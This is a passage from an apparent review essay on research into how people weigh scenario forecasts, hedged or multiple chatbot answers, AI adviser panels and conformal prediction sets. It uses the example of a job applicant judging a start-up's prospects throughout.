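
### When one scenario changes the meaning of another

Reading opposite scenarios can also change what people expect under each one. In two experiments, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, asked people to forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario would come true. Some read only that scenario, while others also read the opposite one. Those who read both made higher forecasts for the best case and lower forecasts for the worst case, and they were more confident in their forecasts.

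This is called a contrast effect, and it breaks a basic rule for conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if something else is true. Suppose the applicant wants to know how many staff the start-up will have if a larger firm acquires it. The answer depends on the buyer and its plans, so it should not change because the applicant has also read about a future in which the company closes. Reading about closure might reasonably change the applicant's separate estimate of how likely an acquisition is.

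The participants' response may have been partly reasonable, because a second story can hint at how extreme the writer meant the first one to be, which is useful if "best case" is vague. The effect could even help someone who uses the best-case and worst-case forecasts as the ends of a range, since people usually make such ranges too narrow. But that would not justify the participants' greater confidence in each forecast. A user who reads all three start-up scenarios together might imagine a more generous buyout and a more disastrous closure than the evidence supports.

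### Which scenario people take seriously

People may also favour the scenario they want to come true. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked students to choose an assignment due within three weeks and predict when they would finish it. In one experiment, some students first wrote a best-case and a worst-case account of how the work would go. They expected to finish 2.9 days before the deadline in the best case and 0.4 days before it in the worst.

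Writing these accounts did not significantly change students' actual predictions, which were much closer to their best-case dates than to their worst-case ones. On average, students predicted they would finish 1.8 days early but finished only 0.7 days early. Their worst-case dates were more accurate than their best-case dates. The pattern was the same whichever account they wrote first, so the pessimistic account's lack of influence was not just a result of it coming second.

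Outsiders responded differently in another experiment, in which 98 students wrote an optimistic or a pessimistic account of completing their own tax return and 98 others each read one. Readers predicted that the writer would finish 21.6 days before the deadline after an optimistic account and 6.4 days before it after a pessimistic one. Readers of pessimistic accounts gave them too much weight. Where the actual date was known, they predicted that writers would finish about six days early, but the writers finished about 13 days early.

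An applicant who badly wants the job may also dismiss the 15% chance that the start-up will close. But the students in these experiments could influence when they finished, which may have made setbacks easier to dismiss. The applicant has little control over whether the start-up survives, and so may take closure more seriously than the students took the possibility of finishing late. Newby-Clark and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's forecasts about an election or their own job search did change after they considered outcomes they did not want.

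### Scenarios as forecast advice

Scenarios can make a forecast more acceptable without making it more accurate. In 1987, Schnaars and Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios along with past sales figures. According to Goodwin and colleagues' review of earlier work, the scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate.

Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013), in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, added a statistical model's forecast to the task. Participants saw this forecast and past data, with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. People changed the model's forecast less when they had scenarios, according to the summary in *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020). Goodwin and Wright (2025), in *Can Narrative-Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, suggest that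 scenarios might make forecasts more acceptable by supplying a clear rationale and context.

This result is compatible with the harm in the demand experiment, where the students had no model's forecast to start from, so the last data point had more influence. If they had been given the software's forecast, they would have done better to leave it unchanged, since it was much more accurate than their own. But if a model's forecast is poor, a persuasive set of scenarios could discourage people from correcting it. Confidence intervals made even random sports predictions more persuasive, and scenarios may have the same effect. The applicant could accept the chatbot's 60% figure because the three stories sound sensible, without asking how the chatbot arrived at it.

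The tone of a scenario can also influence forecasts. In a later experiment, Önkal and colleagues gave each of 118 people a model's forecasts for 18 phones, with either optimistic or pessimistic stories in mild or strong wording. Both the direction and the strength of the stories affected their forecasts. Each participant who had read optimistic stories then made joint forecasts with one who had read pessimistic stories. The effect of strong wording on one side depended on how strong the other side's wording was. A chatbot that describes closure more vividly than survival might therefore lead the applicant to give closure more weight than its 15% chance warrants. Stating the probability might reduce this effect, but these participants received no probabilities.

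### Fuller scenarios and different decisions

Goodwin and Wright accept that there is little evidence that scenarios reduce biases in forecasting. They suggest this may be because researchers used short scenarios and did not involve the forecasters in writing them. Each story about Product K, for example, was a single paragraph. A company that spends months developing scenarios with its managers might get better results.

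That is a reasonable defence of scenario planning, but it offers less support for chatbots. Chatbot users, like the participants in the experiments, read a few lines that someone else has written instead of taking part in a full planning exercise. The experiments still differ from chatbot use in that most participants in the forecasting experiments were students, the demand and contrast experiments used two extremes instead of a fuller set of outcomes, and none of the advice came from a conversational AI system.

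Phadnis and colleagues tested longer scenarios with experts in three full-day workshops for US transport agencies. Company executives, government planners and other specialists assessed investments such as roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Each expert read a detailed account of one future, watched a video about it and discussed its implications with a group. Later in the day, the experts learned how groups given other futures had assessed the same investments.

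Many experts changed their minds, but they did not become more or less confident overall. In the first workshop, 55% of 343 judgements changed, either in the recommendation or in the expert's confidence in it. In the second, 69% of 285 judgements changed, while average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty. Experts favoured an investment more if it proved useful in the future they had studied, and less if it did not. After considering several futures, they also preferred more flexible ways of making particular investments.

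The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion might have produced some of these changes without scenarios. The experts also did not write the scenarios themselves, so part of Goodwin and Wright's objection remains untested. Still, the results suggest that longer scenarios can change decisions without making people less confident overall.

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, found a similar effect on decisions. They asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under considerable uncertainty, using a tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but people with scenarios more often chose robust strategies, which perform well across the full range of possible conditions. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

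The different tasks may explain why scenarios helped here but did harm in the demand experiment. The students needed a good estimate of average demand, and the stories led them away from it. The fishery task required a strategy that would still work if conditions turned out badly, so thinking about extremes was useful. But a robust strategy is not always best, because protecting against a rare disaster can mean worse results in ordinary years.

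The applicant's decision is more like managing a fishery than forecasting phone sales, because the applicant needs to know whether they could cope if the company closed, not exactly how large it will be. Reading about closure might prompt them to ask for a longer notice period or to keep more savings before accepting the offer. Those precautions could be worthwhile even if the scenarios didn't improve the applicant's estimate of the company's chances.

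## How people respond to hedged and multiple answers from chatbots

None of the advice in the scenario experiments came from a chatbot. Researchers who study chatbots have mostly tested simpler ways of showing uncertainty: adding hedges to answers, showing several answers from one model, or showing advice from several AI systems together. Each can make people trust the AI less or follow it less often, but only some have helped people make fewer mistakes. Most of the questions in the chatbot experiments had known answers, unlike the question about the start-up.

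### Hedged answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any source they liked, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had generated the answers, and half were wrong.

One group saw the answers without hedges. For the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

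| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |
| Willingness to depend on the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference on all four measures, but impersonal hedges did not on any. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, though neither kind of hedge changed their beliefs about whether it was competent and honest. One participant who saw first-person hedges called the system "very non-committal". Human advisers who said they were not sure also received lower ratings.

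An exploratory analysis suggests that hedges helped mainly when the AI was wrong. In those cases, participants in the first-person group answered 52.0% of questions correctly when the AI's answer had a hedge and 43.6% when it did not. When the AI was right, a hedge reduced their accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.2%. Impersonal hedges had larger effects, raising accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and lowering it from 94.8% to 83.1% when it was right.

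First-person hedges may also have made people more careful with answers that had no hedge. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, participants in the first-person group answered 43.6% of questions correctly, compared with about 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people doubt the whole system, while "It's not clear" made them doubt only one answer. Participants' comments fit this explanation. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. But the experiment did not test this explanation directly, and the estimates are imprecise.

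Whether random hedges help overall depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is p, the estimates for impersonal hedges imply:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × 15.2 − p × 11.7 percentage points

The change is zero when p is about 0.57. First-person hedges raised users' accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right, so their break-even point is about 0.74. Random hedges would therefore help users of a system that is right half the time, but might harm users of one that is right 95% of the time. These figures are rough, but they give developers a reason to match hedges to the system's real uncertainty. Even in this experiment, people who saw hedged answers did no better than people who had no AI answers.

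The effect of a hedge can also depend on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual speakers hard trivia questions with the beginning of an AI answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They were more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. This may be because hedges are more common in Japanese, so people take them less seriously.

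Language models follow similar conventions. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to express its certainty, it used weak wording in 59% of its Japanese answers, but moderate or strong wording in 96% of its English answers. The extra caution in Japanese may not protect users, because they also discount hedges more in Japanese than in English. A stated probability might carry the same meaning across languages, but the experiment did not test this.

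### More detailed displays and general warnings

Showing uncertainty in more detail does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and gave them AI answers, half of which were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. Another group saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw darker shading on the more uncertain words. The last group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

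None of the displays significantly changed participants' accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%, or their trust in the system. However, people who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often, on 73.0% of questions compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty information. People who saw the diagram were less confident in their own answers but checked less. They clicked the AI's links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without any display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%.

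The diagram is the display most like a multi-scenario output, because it included reasons why the main answer might be wrong. One participant who saw it felt no need to check because the tool had summarised "all key information". An applicant who reads three scenarios with precise probabilities might likewise feel that the chatbot has covered everything, and never ask to see the company's accounts. By contrast, participants in the 2024 experiment searched the internet more often after an answer with a first-person hedge, perhaps because a bare hedge gives people so little information.

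Villavicencio and colleagues suggest two reasons why accuracy did not improve: the questions were hard even for people who checked, and language models often underestimate their own uncertainty. If the scores were misleading, this experiment cannot show how people would use accurate ones.

General warnings about AI can lower trust without making people more confident in deciding when to use it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 people sample health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the standard disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other four groups first read cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer. The groups that read the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 for the disclaimer group, and trust was lower still when the cards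 focused on health risks. Their confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot for health information was 3.85, not significantly different from the disclaimer group's 3.97.

The lack of improvement is understandable, because a warning that applies to every answer does not help people tell good answers from bad ones. The effect also depended on the reader. Among people who knew more about AI, those who read the cards were more confident about when to use it than those who saw only the disclaimer. Among people who were less fond of analytical thinking, the card readers were less confident than the disclaimer group. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, so it is unclear whether the loss of trust was useful.

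### Several answers from one chatbot

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it chooses its words partly at random. Showing several of these answers reveals disagreements that a single answer would hide. In *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), 252 participants read one, two or three short ChatGPT passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each passage supported either the United Kingdom, the correct answer in the experiment, or Germany, the incorrect one. Participants then answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's ability.

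People rated the AI as less capable when its passages disagreed. One participant wrote, "You can’t trust it to give you a real answer." People who read inconsistent passages had similar average comprehension scores to those who read consistent ones. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many passages were correct, inconsistency was associated with an increase of 0.13 standard deviations in comprehension and a drop of 0.16 in the AI's perceived ability. The gain in comprehension was statistically significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three.

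This result is weaker evidence of better understanding than it first appears. People scored higher when more of the passages were correct, so the comprehension score partly measured whether they had received accurate information. Whenever two passages disagreed, exactly one was correct. The design therefore cannot fully separate the effect of noticing a conflict from the effect of seeing a correct passage next to an incorrect one.

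The researchers also resampled their data to imitate AI systems with accuracy rates from 50% to 98%. Reading two passages improved comprehension more as accuracy rose, even though two highly accurate passages would rarely disagree. Some of the benefit may come from reading the same information twice in different words. Reading three passages did not have the same benefit, perhaps because it was too much to read.

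The clearest change was that people followed the AI less often when its passages disagreed. Of the 57 participants whose first answer differed from the AI's and who then saw either one passage or several that agreed, 54 switched to the AI's answer. When three passages split two to one, a smaller share switched to the majority answer. They switched about as often when the majority was right (27 of 38) as when it was wrong (11 of 16), so disagreement didn't make them better at deciding when to follow the AI.

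Larger sets of answers can also create false reassurance. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested this with 19 people at a university. Each saw a single GPT-4 answer and two sets of ten answers to the same question, in varying order. In one set, colours marked similarities between the answers. The researchers found no statistically significant differences in trust, workload or how human the AI seemed, but the sample was too small to rule out real differences.

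In interviews, some participants said they checked the ten answers against one another. One thought the system seemed "pretty reliable" because the answers were so similar. Another thought the variety showed how much the system knew, so differences between answers do not always lower a user's opinion of the system.

Agreement between answers from one model can mislead because the same flaw may affect all of them. In one puzzle, the model had to work out which of Keira, Clarissa and Olive has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and both have brothers. Olive has only a sister, so the answer is Clarissa. Eight of the ten published sample answers began by naming Keira. Several of these went on to explain that Keira's brother must be younger, so a careful reader could spot the mistake, but someone who only counted the answers would get the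 puzzle wrong.

People sometimes notice contradictions within a single answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with explanations, and three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million.

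Participants agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, and still agreed with 69.7% when the explanation contradicted the answer. They also rated inconsistent explanations as weaker justifications, at an average of 5.13 out of 7 compared with 5.59 for consistent ones. The contradictions were useful warnings because they appeared only in wrong answers. But the researchers did not add them deliberately, so differences between the questions might explain some of the effect.

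The same experiment shows that a fluent explanation can satisfy people without making them more accurate. When the AI was wrong and gave no sources, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time without an explanation and 27.6% with one. Their accuracy was 21.8% without an explanation and 17.2% with one. If developers judged answers by how few people asked for more information, they would favour the version with an explanation, even though it was less helpful.

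### Panels of AI advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* tested panels of one, three or five AI advisers with 260 people. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. The advisers were simple statistical models called decision trees, each correct in exactly 70% of cases. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for their predictions.

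Participants were about 64% accurate on average before they saw any advice. On the income task, final accuracy was 70.6% for people with one AI adviser and 73.7% for people with three. On the dating task, the medians were 64% with one adviser and 68% with three. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

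In theory, larger panels should help more. If each adviser were right 70% of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right 78.4% of the time with three advisers and 83.7% with five. The real advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some mistakes and would have gained less from voting. But participants did not simply follow the majority either. When they initially disagreed with it, how often they switched depended heavily on how united the panel was:

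| Panel's answers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AIs, all agree | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three AIs, split two to one | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, all agree | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five AIs, split four to one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, split three to two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Participants were more likely to follow a unanimous panel than a divided one, even when the panel was wrong. In the income task with three advisers, participants who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 90% of the time when the panel was correct and unanimous, compared with 46% when it was correct but divided. Participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time against a unanimous wrong panel, compared with 60% against a divided one. Unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones, so yielding to the pressure to agree was not simply irrational.

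A single dissenting adviser could make people less likely to follow the majority, but they could still benefit from the advice. When five advisers split four to one, participants' final answers were more accurate than their first ones on all three tasks. With a three-to-two split, accuracy did not significantly improve on any task, and people became less confident in their income and reoffending predictions. One participant in a three-adviser group wrote that disagreement "confused me". People rated the advice about equally useful regardless of panel size.

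Another 88 people saw three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These features did not significantly affect accuracy or how often people followed the advice, but they did raise its usefulness rating for the dating predictions from 3.30 to 4.19 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The reoffending task is one of the closest here to the start-up question because it concerns what someone will do over the next two years. A three-to-two split is only a count of advisers, who may all rely on the same misleading clue, so it does not amount to a 60% chance of reoffending. Participants had to work out how much weight to give the split, whereas the three-scenario reply includes probabilities.

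People may react differently to multiple answers when no answer is correct. *More Isn't Always Better* cites an earlier experiment in which people discussed social issues with several AI agents and did not treat agreement among the agents as a sign of reliability. That is reasonable if the agents are expressing values rather than predicting an outcome. Results from chatbots that present several opinions therefore may not apply to chatbots that present several possible futures.

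### When the system also gives a combined answer

Disagreement may matter less if the AI still makes one overall recommendation. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that used both photos and technical specifications. Some saw only the system's combined advice, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photos and from the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed.

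Mishra and colleagues found that people followed the combined advice more often when they could see that the separate assessments agreed, but seeing a conflict did not change their decisions. The researchers had expected the assessments to be most useful when they conflicted. Seeing agreement did not help people spot mistakes. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate, whether or not they saw the separate assessments.

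Participants had some reason to trust agreement, since two sources that agree are usually more likely to be right, but the researchers had deliberately removed that connection. It is more surprising that people ignored conflicts, because disagreement within the AI panels had made people much less likely to follow the majority. The combined advice may explain the difference, because people could accept it without resolving the conflict themselves.

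The same could happen when a chatbot presents several scenarios. If it calls survival the most likely outcome, the applicant might treat that as its recommendation and ignore the other two scenarios. Leaving out the probabilities would make this harder, but the applicant would then have to guess how likely each scenario is.

### Why trust can fall while understanding improves

A contradiction can lower people's trust in an AI while teaching them something true about it. If a chatbot answers the same question with the United Kingdom once and Germany another time, at least one answer must be wrong. A reader who assumed the chatbot was always right has learned that it can be wrong and should trust it less, even without knowing which country is correct.

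The conflict may also make people read more carefully. Lee and colleagues attribute their comprehension result to desirable difficulty, the idea that a manageable obstacle can help people learn by making them think harder. One participant wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". Inconsistency was associated with better scores on the main answer and on a detail that differed between the British and German passages, but not on a detail that was the same in all of them. This is consistent with people looking more closely at the parts that differed, although seeing more correct information could have had a similar effect.

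The results for three passages and for the closely divided panels suggest that more difficulty does not always help. Lower trust does not guarantee better decisions either, and it may do harm when the AI is usually right.

Live scenarios also differ from contradictory answers because survival, acquisition and closure can all be part of one accurate forecast, whereas the United Kingdom and Germany cannot both have the most Nobel laureates. The applicant has no reason to think less of the chatbot just because it mentions three outcomes, but people who are used to single answers might see the list as indecision and trust the chatbot less. These experiments do not show how often that would happen, because their conflicting answers were rival claims about a question with one correct answer.

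### Comparing one forecast with weighted scenarios

None of these experiments compared a chatbot's single forecast on an open question with several weighted scenarios. The experiments on reoffending and dating predictions came closest, but each prediction had only two possible outcomes, and each adviser chose one without giving a probability. The experiments on conflicting passages and hedges used factual questions. It is therefore unclear whether users would trust the three-scenario reply about the start-up more or less than the flat prediction, or whether it would help them make better decisions.

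A direct test could randomly give people one of four replies to the same question about the future, all based on the same evidence. The first would be a flat prediction, the second would give only the most likely outcome and its probability, the third would give three scenarios with their probabilities, and the fourth would give the same scenarios without probabilities. Comparing the second and third would show whether naming the alternatives helps beyond admitting that the main forecast might be wrong. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether people need the numbers to use the list well.

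Participants would estimate the chance of each outcome before and after reading the reply, then make a decision that depended on more than the most likely outcome. For the start-up, they might choose how much of their pay to take in company shares or how much savings to keep. The researchers would need many such questions.

Researchers should also ask people to rate the reply twice, once when they read it and again after they learn what happened. A flat prediction that the company would survive might get the best ratings at first. If the company then closed, people who had read the three scenarios might be more satisfied with the advice, especially if it had led them to keep more savings.

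## Whether lists of candidate answers improve decisions

The existing experiments closest to that test use questions that already have a correct answer, such as what a photograph shows. An AI system can give the most likely answer or list several candidates. A list built to contain the correct answer a chosen percentage of the time is called a prediction set, and it resembles a multi-scenario reply without probabilities. Prediction sets have helped people in several experiments, though the benefit depends on the length of the list and whether the person can tell the candidates apart.

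### Building a list with a known success rate

Conformal prediction varies how many candidate answers a system lists, using past cases to decide which answers to leave out. Always listing the three most likely answers gives too many for an easy case and may give too few for a hard one.

Suppose a hospital has a model that gives each possible diagnosis a probability, and wants lists that include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time. It also has 99 past cases with known diagnoses, none of which the developers used to train the model. The hospital then takes three steps:

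1. It scores each past case as one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A probability of 0.70 gives a score of 0.30, so a high score means the model did badly.
2. It sorts the scores and takes a cut-off. The position of the cut-off is the number of past cases plus one, multiplied by the target rate and rounded up if necessary. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
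3. For a new patient, it scores every possible diagnosis in the same way and lists those that score no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. A patient whose four possible diagnoses have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 gets a list of three. If the leading diagnosis has a probability of 0.92, the others total 0.08, so the list contains only that diagnosis.

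*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method works. If the new patient comes from the same population as the past ones, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest scores, in which case the list includes the true diagnosis. This holds even for a poor model, although a poor model will usually need longer lists.

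The 90% is an average over many patients and does not apply to each list. Lists for common diseases might include the true diagnosis 97% of the time and lists for rare ones only 60%. Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee the rate for every individual case without further assumptions about the data. The guarantee also averages over the different sets of past cases a hospital might have. With only 99 past cases, the long-run rate at one hospital would usually fall between 83% and 95%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few past cases, because it holds on average for any number of them. The guarantee can also fail if the patients change, for example when a new disease appears.

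Under the simple score, a patient with ten equally likely diagnoses would get an empty list, because none of them reaches a probability of 0.15. To avoid this flaw, researchers often use scores that add up the probabilities from the top of the ranking and penalize long lists.

The start-up's three outcomes have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, so a cut-off of 0.85 would put all of them on the list. If no other outcomes are possible, the list excludes nothing, and the applicant learns only the names of the outcomes from it.

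### Lists that vary in length

In one of the first randomised trials of these lists, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave each of 450 people one of three tasks. Participants identified an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a list that varied in length. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

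People with varying lists were the most accurate on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they answered 59.1% of questions correctly, compared with 55.4% for people with fixed lists. The varying lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, so people may have done better partly because they had less to read. Another 50 people, who were given longer varying lists, answered 56.9% of the emotion questions correctly, though that drop could be due to chance.

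People given lists of varying length had their largest advantage over the other groups when the list contained only one answer. A single answer is more informative when the system gives several answers in doubtful cases. A chatbot that always presented three scenarios, even when the evidence was clear, would lose this benefit.

The trial had no group that saw only the model's top answer, so it does not show that a list is better than a single answer. On the emotion task, the top answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have scored higher by copying it than they did with either kind of list. The same was true of the task with names. On the photographs, people were more accurate than the model even without help.

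The instructions also overstated what the method can support. The screen for the emotion task showed "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the list, which presents an average over many questions as the probability for one question. People chose an answer from the varying list about as often as the stated rate suggested, but they were shown the correct answer after every question and so could learn how reliable the lists were. An applicant who gets one forecast about one company can't learn this from earlier results.

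### One answer, ten answers or a varying list

In 2022, Babbar and others compared lists with single answers. People given lists reported more trust in the system and found it more useful, according to Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. But each group had only 15 people, and Cresswell and colleagues point out that the experimenters chose the images by hand to highlight cases where the single answer was wrong.

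Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 600 people who each labelled 16 images. Participants chose from 1,000 labels and could search for ones the model had not suggested. A quarter had no help, a quarter saw the model's top answer, a quarter saw its top ten and a quarter saw a varying list. The top answer and the top ten came with the model's confidence in each answer, but the varying list did not. Some images were similar to the model's training data. The researchers distorted the others with effects such as blur, snow and frost to make them unlike that data.

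| Images | Average length of varying list | Accuracy with one answer | Accuracy with ten answers | Accuracy with varying list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, shorter lists | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, shorter lists | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, longer lists | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On hard but familiar images, people given short lists clearly did better than people given one answer. When the lists for such images averaged about 52 labels, the accuracy of people using them fell to 52.8%. The model produces longer lists for harder images, so those images were probably harder too, and list length may not explain the whole drop.

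The results for easy unfamiliar images show more directly that extra candidates can reduce accuracy. All three displays always contained the right label for these images, but people were most accurate with one answer and least accurate with the varying list. The varying list may also have been at a disadvantage because it lacked confidence scores.

The large gains on hard unfamiliar images should be interpreted cautiously, because the model's top answer was wrong for all ten images with shorter lists and for nine of the ten with longer lists. The varying list included the right label for nine images in each group. Even so, the longer lists did not improve on the 52.2% accuracy of people without help. For the images with shorter lists, people without help were right 23.6% of the time, about half as often as people with lists.

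Lists may also discourage people from looking further. On the unfamiliar images, 48% of people given varying lists took every answer from the list, while only 3% of people given one answer accepted it every time. This was partly sensible, because the list usually deserved more trust than the single answer, but a user who never looks beyond the list will be wrong whenever it omits the right answer.

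At the end, participants said how much they would pay for the same kind of help again. The averages were $1.70 for one answer, $1.84 for ten and $1.78 for the varying list, too close to show a preference. Users did not value a list much less than a single answer, although this measure may be too noisy to detect a modest difference.

### Who benefits from the lists

Lists can contain the right answer equally often for two groups of people and still improve decisions about one group more than the other. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested this with 600 people in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. One task was to identify the occupation of a person in a photograph. The model was less accurate for older people, so it needed longer lists to include the right occupation as often for them as for younger people. Compared with no help, these lists raised the odds of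 a correct answer by 37% for photographs of younger people. For photographs of older people, the odds fell by 9%, which could be due to chance.

In all three tasks, making the lists equally likely to contain the right answer for each group made the benefits more unequal. The inequality followed differences in the length of the lists, and differences in how often they contained the right answer did not explain it. A developer who checked only how often the lists contained the right answer could therefore miss that some users were getting little from them.

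### Making people choose from the list

A system can also forbid any answer that is not on its list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports an experiment with 2,751 people in which those who had to choose from the list did better than those who could ignore it. The restriction removes the need to judge when to trust the system. But someone who would have found the right answer alone will fail if it is not on the list. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) reports a trade-off between reducing this harm and raising average accuracy.

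The same idea can work for a series of actions. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a forest fire by putting out one burning square at a time. An AI system rated the burning squares and let players choose only from the best ones. With the most effective setting, which allowed only squares that the AI rated almost as highly as its first choice, players scored about 30% better than people who chose freely and about 2% better than the AI playing alone. The researchers picked that setting using results from the same games, so the advantage over the AI may be slightly exaggerated.

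These players were choosing what to do, but the job applicant first needs to know what might happen. A chatbot cannot sensibly forbid the applicant from considering a fourth outcome, such as a merger of equals. It could narrow the applicant's options, for example to accepting the job, declining it or asking for better terms, but this would require knowing what the applicant wants.

### What to do with a list that has no probabilities

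Hullman and colleagues argue that there is no single best way to use a prediction set. Someone with reliable probabilities can weigh the gain or loss from each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the best average result. A prediction set lists candidates without showing which are more likely, so users have to judge that themselves.

Suppose that taking the start-up job is worth 10 points to the applicant if the company stays independent, 4 if a larger firm acquires it and −20 if it closes. Staying in the current job is worth 0. With the chatbot's probabilities, the value of taking the job is:

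0.60 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 − 0.15 × 20 = 4

The applicant should therefore accept. An applicant who sees the same outcomes without probabilities might treat them as equally likely, get an average of −2, and decline. A cautious applicant who looks only at the worst outcome would also decline, while one already confident of survival would accept. Each response is reasonable, and the list gives no grounds for preferring one.

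Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and others that someone who wants to limit their worst losses does best by planning for the worst outcome on the list. This rule may suit a doctor choosing between risky treatments, but it would lead many people to turn down good jobs.

Real users have other strategies. Some participants in the image-labelling experiment formed their own opinion and then checked it against the list, while others used the list to decide what to look for. In interviews by other researchers, doctors described using lists to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. A list might serve these purposes well even without theoretical guidance on how best to use it.

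People do not always use probabilities well either, which also weakens the argument against lists. Probabilities can even mislead someone who has information the model lacks, if that person gives them too much weight. Hullman and colleagues accept that the gap in the theory is not necessarily a reason to avoid prediction sets. For a chatbot, though, the simplest solution is to include the probabilities in the list, provided that they are reliable.

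### Lists of possible diagnoses

Doctors already use differential diagnoses, which are ranked lists of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, to choose tests. In the simulated consultations described in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, primary care doctors listed at least three conditions for every patient and more than five on average. Doctors are therefore unlikely to see a list as indecision.

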